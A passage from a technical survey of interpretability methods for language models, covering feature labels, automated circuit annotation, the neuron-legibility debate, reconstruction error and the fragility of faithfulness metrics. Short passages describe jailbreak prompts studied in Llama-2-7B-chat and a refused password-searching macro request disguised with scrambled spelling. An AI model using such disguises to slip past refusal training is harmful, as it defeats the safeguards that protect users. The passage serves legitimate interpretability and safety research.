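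A detection test would not correct the impression. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of passages on which the feature fires and random passages on which it is silent, and answers "fires" whenever a passage is about Texas. The judge classifies 91% of the first group correctly. Only 800 of the 99,780 silent passages concern Texas, so the judge classifies 99% of the second group correctly. Overall accuracy is 95%, even though the feature is silent on four out of five Texas passages. If the silent passages in the test were all about Texas, the judge would get every one of them wrong and overall accuracy would be 45%, worse than guessing. The score therefore depends heavily on which passages the testers use as negative examples.

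#### Absorption

Low recall of this kind occurs in real sparse autoencoders, and training encourages it. David Chanin and colleagues described the effect in 2024 and called it feature absorption. They looked for features that track a word's first letter, which is easy to check. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired on that word instead, and it also carried the "starts with S" information.

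The cause is the penalty on active features. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would have to activate both each time the word appears. If the "short" feature absorbs the direction for S, the dictionary can reconstruct the activation just as well with one active feature and a lower penalty. The penalty favors the same result wherever one concept implies another. For example, a "Texas" feature could fail to activate on passages about Houston because a "Houston" feature already includes the Texas direction.

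Absorption causes problems for experiments as well as for labels. A researcher who ablates the "Texas" feature to test how the model performs without information about Texas would leave that information in place wherever the "Houston" feature is active. These exceptions are hard to predict from the label because they depend on which more specific features the dictionary contains.

#### Labels that change with the text or the dictionary

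Doubts about relying on top passages are older than sparse autoencoders. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. For individual neurons, they gathered the most strongly activating sentences from several text datasets. A neuron's sentences often shared a clear theme within one dataset, but the theme differed between datasets. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. An analyst with only one dataset would have labeled the neuron confidently and seen no sign of a problem.

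BERT is a small, old model, so the result is weak evidence of how often the illusion occurs in current ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed testing a label on more than one dataset, and that remedy still applies. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the finding among the observations that led researchers from neurons towards learned features.

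Learned features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger sparse autoencoder often splits a feature into narrower ones, so that "Texas" becomes Texas law, Texas football and so on. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction. Some features improved it, which means they held information the smaller dictionary had missed entirely. Others were finer versions of features the smaller dictionary already had, and could replace them. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on the features of another, and it split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

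Neither dictionary size is the correct one, so the labelled parts in an explanation depend partly on which size was chosen for training. The description "Texas" can still be true, but a concept could lack a box just because the dictionary was too small to include it.

#### What the model uses the unit for

Even a label that predicted every activation would describe only when a unit fires, not how it affects the output. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which one neuron in layer 28 pushes the output towards "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to respond to an unrelated mix of computer security and scripture, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. The automated description of when it activates does not mention "John".

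The same confusion can arise inside an attribution graph. Birardi and Paulo found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, so an analyst with only that prompt might dismiss it as a detector of "is". When they ran five related prompts, the feature peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time shortly before the word "capital". Its strongest activation, more than 15 times that on the original prompt, was on a "the" directly before "capital". They relabelled it as a feature that promotes "capital" in the output.

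Trying related prompts is an easy check, but testing a claim about how the model uses a feature requires an intervention, such as the swaps from one state to another in the previous section. Those swaps, however, can hardly distinguish between two quite different ways of grouping the features in the Dallas graph. Birardi and Paulo compared a person's grouping with their automatic one by amplifying each in turn to push prompts about the other 49 states towards Austin. The handmade groups succeeded for 38 states, the much larger automatic groups for 40, and random features for none.

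### Labelling whole graphs automatically

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel and colleagues wanted to know how simple an automated method could be and still work. In their method, GPT-5 mini describes each feature, then uses the descriptions, the prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens to sort the features into supernodes. A final pass merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. Processing a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents, and one with some 585 features costs about 60 cents.

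They used two detection tests to compare the result with 15 human-annotated graphs, all for Gemma-2-2B. In the first, a language model reads a supernode's description and has to pick out which one of ten described features belongs to it. In the second, the model has to find the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Finding the feature | Finding the texts | Features per group |
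|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |

People and the pipeline score practically the same at finding texts. The pipeline's lead in finding features is harder to interpret, because that test compares descriptions with other descriptions. A language model writes a phrase for each feature, then summarises the phrases into a name for the group, and the judge matches the name to one of the phrases. Groups with similar phrases will score well whether or not the phrases are accurate. The wrong options also come from ungrouped features, and when the pipeline sorts the whole graph, these are mostly features it judged irrelevant. That probably makes the final increase to 93.4% easier to achieve than it looks.

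The more convincing test used 100 questions of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Of the other three, two had the features in the graph but the pipeline overlooked them, and one had no such features in its pruned graph. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, which is evidence that the model uses the features as well as evidence that they fire. The effect also held on questions that Gemma initially got wrong, so a graph can contain a "Texas" supernode even when the model fails to name Austin.

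GPT-5 mini can already connect Dallas to Texas, and it receives the prompt while it sorts, so it could easily find a step that anyone would expect. On arithmetic, where the known mechanism is less obvious from the question, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture it.

#### Screening for surprising graphs

Labels that take little effort to produce make it possible to search for mechanisms that nobody expected. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, after filtering out those with a dull or obvious next word, and annotated a small graph for each. Each graph kept only the nodes with the top 40% of the influence on the output, half the default threshold in circuit tracing. A second model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting each annotated graph was. The researchers reviewed the top ten by hand and presented two.

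In one of the two examples, Gemma continues the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contains several supernodes about rivers, although the text never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that the river features reflect planning ahead. That may be right, but "North Fork" is a typical name for a branch of a river, so the river features could also favour "Fork" directly, with no plan for the words after it. To test for planning, researchers could suppress the river features, supply "Fork" anyway, and see whether the model still names a river.

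In the other graph, the model has to complete the name of an Academy Award, and each likely category has its own supernode. The model seems to promote several answers in parallel, which needs less interpretation.

Two graphs picked out of 1,000 for being surprising aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how often models plan. Screening for surprises can also raise the share of errors. Suppose that two graphs in 1,000 contain a surprising mechanism, and that in ten others a few bad labels happen to combine into something that looks like one. Bad labels then spoil only 1% of the collection, but a judge that looks for surprises will select all 12 graphs, and ten of those (83%) are spurious. The more unexpected the pattern a screener looks for, the larger the share of mistakes among the hits is likely to be, because mistakes are a common source of unexpected patterns.

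Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses and call the search a proof of concept. A list with many false leads is usable for that purpose, as long as researchers test each lead by other means before calling it a finding.

### The case that neurons are already legible

Most of the difficulties so far come from learned dictionaries, which researchers adopted because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning that each had several unrelated functions. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this view was largely mistaken, that most neurons are legible, and that researchers had misread the most famous counterexamples.

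One of those was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It turned out to detect a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarizing MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. Another was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if it were being stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata and Chris Olah found that circuit in 2019, but Cammarata now writes that nothing later in the network uses the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

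For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the automated labelling project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure progress.

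Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. He also describes a common pattern in which a neuron first detects one thing and then extends to related things during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This history explains the neuron's behavior and counters the claim that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. But a reader who has only the label "iy" would still be wrong about part of what the neuron does.

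The technical companion to the essay has stronger evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time against random text.
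- A simulator predicted the neuron's activations token by token. Putting the predicted values in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
- A writer used the description to compose text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The invented Texas feature passes the first kind of test with the same score, so that test alone does not establish recall. The simulation test is much better because it measures whether the description is good enough to keep the model working. It applies to strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find most of a neuron's influence. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

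Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that models compress concepts in the residual stream, but that doing so in the MLP neurons too would create too much interference. If she is right, individual neurons could be readable even though the residual stream that carries information between them mixes concepts.

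Descriptions are evidently also good enough in practice to find relevant neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their top passages, automated descriptions and effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

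#### Replies to the essay

Some replies were unenthusiastic. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' unpublished architectures.

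Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. Within each of four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have so many more.

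The same reply raises the possibility that neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective because each receives only a few kinds of token. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The check has not yet covered the model that Goodfire used, where the router depends less on which token it receives. No one outside Goodfire has tested the 90% figure either, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will.

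Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected, again according to *Media Monitor*, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles for which someone can name a main job. Hilton's concerns how the whole model works, and a prediction that requires 286,000 neurons would need a great deal of explaining even if every neuron had a perfect label. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

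## How much of the model the explanation does not cover

A dictionary of features could have perfect labels and still miss part of what the model computes. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders reconstruct activations with some error, and pruning an attribution graph discards more. The unexplained remainder is the share of activations, influence or performance that an explanation does not account for. Completeness and replacement scores measure the remainder for influence within a single attribution graph. For a dictionary as a whole, researchers usually report how far its reconstructions are from the real activations and how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on them.

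### Variance unexplained

Let x be an activation (a list of numbers), x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always gives the average activation scores 1. Some researchers report 1 − FVU instead, under the name explained variance, as in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data.

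The formula weights every direction in the activations equally, whether or not later layers use it. For example, suppose that activations vary along two independent directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second. The model answers "yes" if the second value is positive, which happens half the time, and "no" otherwise. An explanation that keeps only the first direction has an FVU of 1/100, so it covers 99% of the variance, but it predicts the model's answers no better than chance. Keeping only the second direction would predict every answer, even though it leaves 99% of the variance unexplained.

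In real dictionaries, reconstruction error and damage to the model's predictions usually fall together. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the two fell together along a smooth curve as they enlarged an autoencoder while keeping the number of active features fixed. But the relationship did not hold in some other comparisons, such as when they changed the number of active features after training.

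FVU also does not measure whether the features are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could hold a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a less artificial case, in 200 training runs on synthetic data made from 256 known features compressed into 64 dimensions. None of the runs recovered a single true feature by the criteria set in advance, and the paper concludes that near-perfect reconstruction is possible without recovering any. The runs covered only part of the planned range of settings, so they do not show how often this happens with language models.

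Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the best evidence comes from comparing several measures of quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders for *SAEBench* and scored them on eight measures. The Matryoshka autoencoder was slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate features, so a researcher who chose by FVU alone would have rejected it.

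### Loss recovered

The second measure avoids part of this problem, because it looks at what the model does with the reconstruction. A language model's loss is the average, over many tokens of text, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Researchers insert the reconstruction in place of the real activation, let the rest of the model run and measure the loss again. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define loss recovered as

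loss recovered = 1 − (L_expl − L_orig) ÷ (L_zero − L_orig)

where L_orig is the original model's loss, L_expl is the loss with the reconstruction inserted and L_zero is the loss after zero ablation.

Loss recovered depends as much on how badly zero ablation breaks the model as on how good the explanation is. If the original loss is 3.0, the zero-ablation loss is 12.0 and the loss with the explanation inserted is 3.3, the explanation raises the loss by 0.3 and zero ablation raises it by 9.0. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.3/9.0, or 96.7%, which makes the explanation look almost complete. If zero ablation had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same explanation would have scored 70%.

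Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the raw losses for their autoencoders, which show how large this effect is in practice. The table gives three of their results for Google's Gemma-7B, each from a standard autoencoder at one place in the model.

| Place in the model | Original loss | With reconstruction | Zero ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 2.543 | 3.195 | 30.359 | 97.7% |
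| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.543 | 2.565 | 2.588 | 51.0% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 2.543 | 2.397 | 3.082 | 127.0% |

The residual-stream autoencoder did about 30 times as much damage as the MLP one, yet scored nearly twice as high. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so setting it to zero gives a baseline loss of 30. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5. Almost any reconstruction scores well against a baseline so much worse than uniform guessing.

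The score is also limited because loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how closely it matches the original model. In the bottom row, inserting that reconstruction improved the model's predictions and pushed the score above 100%, even though the improvement is a departure from the original model. Changes can also cancel out, so a reconstruction that made the model better at French and worse at chemistry could leave the average loss unchanged. The KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities catches such differences, and Gao and colleagues report it too.

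#### Converting loss to training compute

A rise of 0.3 in loss is hard to judge by itself. It can be read as a drop of about 26% in the probability the model typically gives the correct token, since e^−0.3 is 0.74. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the computing power needed to train an ordinary language model to the same loss.

Measuring the gap in training compute makes small differences in loss look much larger, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Imagine a family of models in which every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.3. A rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 would cancel the last tenfold increase. An explanation with 96.7% of the loss recovered would reduce the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute.

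Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. Loss recovered was 98.2%, but with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The conversion requires the losses of smaller models from the same family, which outsiders often lack, and it doesn't show which abilities have suffered. The 10% is a less misleading measure of damage than 98.2%, but it does not mean that the autoencoder explains a tenth of GPT-4.

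### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses existing autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B to test how much of this dark matter consists of rarer features that a larger dictionary would learn.

They first tried to predict the error, x − x̂, from the activation x with a linear regression. This would fail if the error were random noise, but if the dictionary lacked a feature for some direction, the error would contain whatever x had in that direction, and the regression would predict it. In their headline result, the regression predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size, though across autoencoders the figures ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95%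 for the size.

The regression can predict that the dictionary will miss a certain component of the activation, but it does not show what that component represents. It is useful because it splits the remainder into a linear part, which it predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it does not.

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if it contained features that smaller dictionaries had not yet learned. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size, provided the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers the nonlinear part may have shrunk somewhat, but there were too few autoencoders to be sure. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that their errors fitted a curve that levels off above zero, and had suggested that activations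 might contain denser structure, or noise, that sparse features cannot capture.

The size of a small autoencoder's error on a given token also predicted the size of a larger one's error on that token well. So a larger autoencoder will probably still do relatively badly in contexts that a smaller one handles badly, even if its average error is lower.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and a language model was about five percentage points less accurate at predicting its features from their labels. These differences are small and come from a single original autoencoder, but they are consistent with the scaling results. A better method for choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear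 part almost unchanged.

Two years later, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the origin of the constant part as unresolved. It also warns that papers use "dark matter" for several quantities, including FVU, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

#### Whether the remainder affects behaviour

The size of the remainder matters because later layers seem to use it. Engels and colleagues added each of the two parts of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size.

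On current evidence, the part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is about as important as its size would suggest, at least on average over ordinary text. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that these reconstruction errors damage the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, which would mean that autoencoders miss what matters most. Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee later compared the errors with more realistic random changes, in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the effect disappeared.

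The unexplained remainder in an attribution graph can be much larger than these figures suggest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. They traced features in Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model, and tested how closely their substitute model matched the original on ten samples. The mean KL divergence was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them.

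The second number shows that, without the error nodes, the substitute was much further from the original than a model that had learned nothing. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and replacing its output with equal probabilities for all of them would give a KL divergence of at most 10.4, on the usual definition.

Wagle and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that a faithful graph needs error nodes, but it is at least as much evidence that the readable features explain little. As in Anthropic's graphs, the close match with error nodes would occur however good or bad the dictionary was. The 46.96 figure is not a fair measure of transcoders in general, though. Each transcoder in the study had only 4,096 features, no more than the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream and far fewer than Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error term also included attention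 and other components, so the figure combines poor reconstruction with parts of the model that the researchers never tried to reconstruct.

The remainder also makes their main experiment harder to interpret. Four of 30 jailbreak prompts succeeded. For each of the four, the researchers switched off the three features that had become most active under the attack, but the model still did not refuse. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that targeted interventions improved robustness. From these failures, the researchers infer that the attacks work through many features at once. That may be so, but the cause could equally lie in the error terms, which remain when features are switched off.

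### Unusual inputs

All the measures so far are averages, most of them over ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of what such averages can hide. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with random capitals and scrambled spelling. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, and the natural next step was to trace them back to the parts of the request that had activated them.

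The graph could not trace the refusal back to the scrambled words. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, which represent what the transcoder leaves unexplained, and every path back from the refusal ended in them. The researchers did not find this surprising, since the transcoder had learned from ordinary text and the prompt looked nothing like it. A reader could not have predicted from the transcoder's average reconstruction error that the explanation would fail on this prompt.

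An average over many prompts can hide a large failure on a few. If a dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained on 990 ordinary prompts and 90% on ten disguised ones, the average unexplained variance over all 1,000 is 10.8%. Doubling the number of disguised prompts would raise it only to 11.6%. Yet someone who wants to know why a model refuses or complies with disguised requests has an explanation that covers only a tenth of the variance on those requests. People who attack a model also choose their inputs, and strange spelling is one of the first things they try.

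Larger dictionaries may help, but the benefit may be limited because large and small autoencoders perform poorly on the same contexts. Training on disguised requests might help more, but it would still leave other unfamiliar styles of prompt uncovered.

### Failures with no explanation

What an explanation leaves out can also be whole cases that researchers try to explain and cannot. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by studying models' mistakes on four standard benchmarks instead of the usual short, tidy prompts. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, following instructions and long tasks that require tools. The models were small Qwen3 models with up to four billion parameters.

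For each mistake, the researchers found the first wrong token and a better alternative, then traced the difference between the two logits back through the model. Their method follows influence between whole hidden states (the residual stream at one position and layer), which is coarser than following features but can handle prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. They first checked which input words had pushed the model towards the wrong token. If that didn't suggest a cause, they drew an attribution graph.

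On three of the benchmarks, the input words alone suggested a reason for most of the mistakes. Often the model had given too little weight to something relevant, such as an instruction to avoid commas. On mathematics, a substantial fraction of the mistakes remained unexplained even after the researchers had examined the graph. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415. It correctly began with 1.4, but then predicted 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. No word in the prompt accounts for such an error, and Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining it would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

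The method's coverage also depends on which mistakes are counted. The researchers analysed only "clean" mistakes, in which the model clearly preferred the wrong token and substituting the better one put it back on course. About 37 of 91 mathematics mistakes and 51 of 300 on the long tasks qualified, as did roughly 196 of 926 (21%) across all four benchmarks. This selection is reasonable because poorly defined mistakes rarely have clear explanations, and the method was not tried on the excluded mistakes, so they don't count as failures. But even if the researchers had explained every mistake they analysed, nearly four-fifths of the total would remain unexplained.

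FVU and loss recovered do not measure this kind of remainder. A dictionary could reconstruct the activations behind every one of those mathematics mistakes, and researchers could still not know why the model chose the wrong digit.

### Partial explanations

An incomplete explanation can still be true. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that a faithful and readable decomposition would be useful even if it missed some of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits partial but point out that they still found interesting mechanisms.

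The Dallas example supports them. The swap that changed the answer to "Sacramento" took place in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, with everything the transcoder had failed to capture still running. Learning more about what the transcoder missed might reveal other routes to the answer, but it could not change the result of the swap.

An explanation that leaves a large part of the model uncovered cannot support claims about that part. If half the influence comes from error nodes, it can still be true that "these features promote a refusal", but evidence about the other half is required to show that "only these features promote a refusal" or that "nothing in the model is working against the refusal". The unexplained part can also make predictions about behaviour wrong. If the known features raise the logit for a refusal by 2 and the unexplained part lowers it by 3, the description of the features is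 accurate, but the model is less likely to refuse than it would be without either contribution.

The size of the unexplained part matters more for a claim that a model does nothing else than for a claim that it does a particular thing. Safety questions often involve the first kind of claim, because people want to know that a model has no hidden route to harmful behaviour.

### Reporting the remainder

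A single percentage can leave out a lot, so a useful account of the remainder must give readers enough detail to work out what it means for the inputs they care about. The account below shows how this could look for the earlier example, in which the explanation raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.3. All the other entries are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw losses and baselines | Original 3.0, explanation 3.3, mean ablation 5.0, zero ablation 12.0 |
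| Loss recovered | 85% against mean ablation, 96.7% against zero ablation |
| Rise in loss across prompts | Median 0.1, 95th percentile 1.2, 99th percentile 3.5 |
| Worst cases | The 20 prompts with the largest rise, printed in full; 14 have disguised spelling |
| Attempts to explain single outputs | 100 prompts chosen at random: 30 excluded, 45 analysed without success, 25 explained |

The raw losses let readers choose their own baseline. Stating the number of active features would also help, because reconstruction becomes trivially easy as that number grows. The spread across prompts shows whether the average rise of 0.3 is typical or, as here, comes from a few prompts with very large rises.

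Researchers should search deliberately for worst cases. A random sample of web text will contain few disguised requests for malware, so researchers who care about such requests have to write them and measure separately how much the explanation leaves out on them. Printing the prompts also matters, because a percentile would not reveal a pattern such as disguised spelling.

The bottom row is the one most often missing from published work. Lindsey and colleagues gave a rough version of it, estimating that their graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tan and colleagues counted both the cases they excluded and the ones they could not explain. Without those counts, readers cannot tell whether 25 good explanations came from 25 attempts or from 100.

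## How results change with the analyst's choices

A circuit's score, like loss recovered, depends on the baseline, which is only one of the settings an analyst must choose. Published work offers several defensible options for most of these settings, and researchers have measured how much the circuit, its score and the resulting explanation change with the choice.

### Normalised faithfulness

Wang and colleagues divided the IOI circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gave 87%. Many later researchers first subtract whatever score remains when they ablate everything. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use this formula:

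faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) ÷ (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

The score is usually a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A result of 1, or 100%, means the circuit scores the same as the full model, and 0 means it scores no better than the empty circuit.

Suppose the full model scores 3.0 and the circuit scores 2.7.

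| Empty-circuit score | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 ÷ 3.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.7 ÷ 1.0 | 70% |
| −3 | 5.7 ÷ 6.0 | 95% |

The baseline can be 2 if the ablated model still has information that favours the right answer, or −3 if the replacement activations come from a prompt with the opposite answer. The circuit's score stays at 2.7 in this example to show the effect of the baseline alone, but in practice a different ablation would usually change that score too.

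The faithfulness formula has no upper limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied how the small open model Pythia-70m handles text such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" could be what the politician signed or the subject of the next clause. One circuit, with 65 sparse autoencoder features, had a faithfulness of 3.48 (348%). That is a poor match, because the circuit's preference between the two readings was far stronger than the model's.

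Hanna and Mueller suspect that the circuit lacks many of the features that favour the more obvious reading. Leaving out such features can raise a circuit's faithfulness score. For example, if some features add 5 to a model's logit difference and others subtract 4, the model's logit difference is 1. A circuit with all of the first group, but only enough of the second to subtract 1.5, has a logit difference of 3.5. With a baseline of 0, its faithfulness is 350%. When Hanna and Mueller admitted more features, the score moved unevenly towards 100%, but getting close took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. They acknowledged that they had not described the full mechanism. Changing the features they had labelled reversed the model's preference, while changing random features did not, so the circuit contains relevant parts despite its score.

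Extreme scores also occur when the full model and the empty circuit score almost the same, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the full model scored 3.0 and the empty circuit scored 2.9, the circuit that scored 2.7 would have a faithfulness of −200%.

### The choices

| Choice | Common options | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation value | Zero, an average, a value from another prompt, noise | Whether information common to all prompts survives |
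| Corrupted prompt | Swapped names, unrelated names, random noise | Which information the experiment removes |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability, accuracy, KL divergence | Which part of the output counts |
| Unit | Nodes or edges | Whether an ablation reaches every later component or just one |
| Token positions | All, or those named in the explanation | Whether the circuit may use other parts of the text |
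| Circuit size | A number of edges or a cut-off | How much of the model the circuit contains |
| Prompt wording | One template or many | Which sentences stand for the task |

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared some of these options for activation patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later examined a larger set in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that small changes in the method can greatly alter a circuit's score. They also found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same combination of methods.

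Miller and colleagues' main case was the IOI circuit. The 87% score came from a test that ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, treating each token position separately. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially, and the median was well over 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so the edge test fits their hypothesis better than the original test did. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position. Averaging over more sentences raised them.

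Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer model. It did much better in an edge test that used average activations than in one that used activations from other prompts. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With average activations, a model that has lost all information about the athlete still guesses correctly about a third of the time. Activations from a prompt about another athlete introduce the wrong sport, and the circuit's accuracy in that test was 0%. This result doesn't refute the work of the researchers who found the circuit, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to describe everything it needs.

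#### When the ablation changes the question

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the program uses from one edge is each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but replacing the activation with one from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can omit the edge.

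Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model. The algorithms replaced activations with those from other inputs, but the reference circuit used to score them was defined for zero ablation, so all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation and applied all three algorithms to edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

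In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, explaining why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all calls for zero ablation, while explaining which name it picks, given that it will output one, calls for mean ablation. Neither method is correct in general, so two circuits may differ only because the researchers asked different questions.

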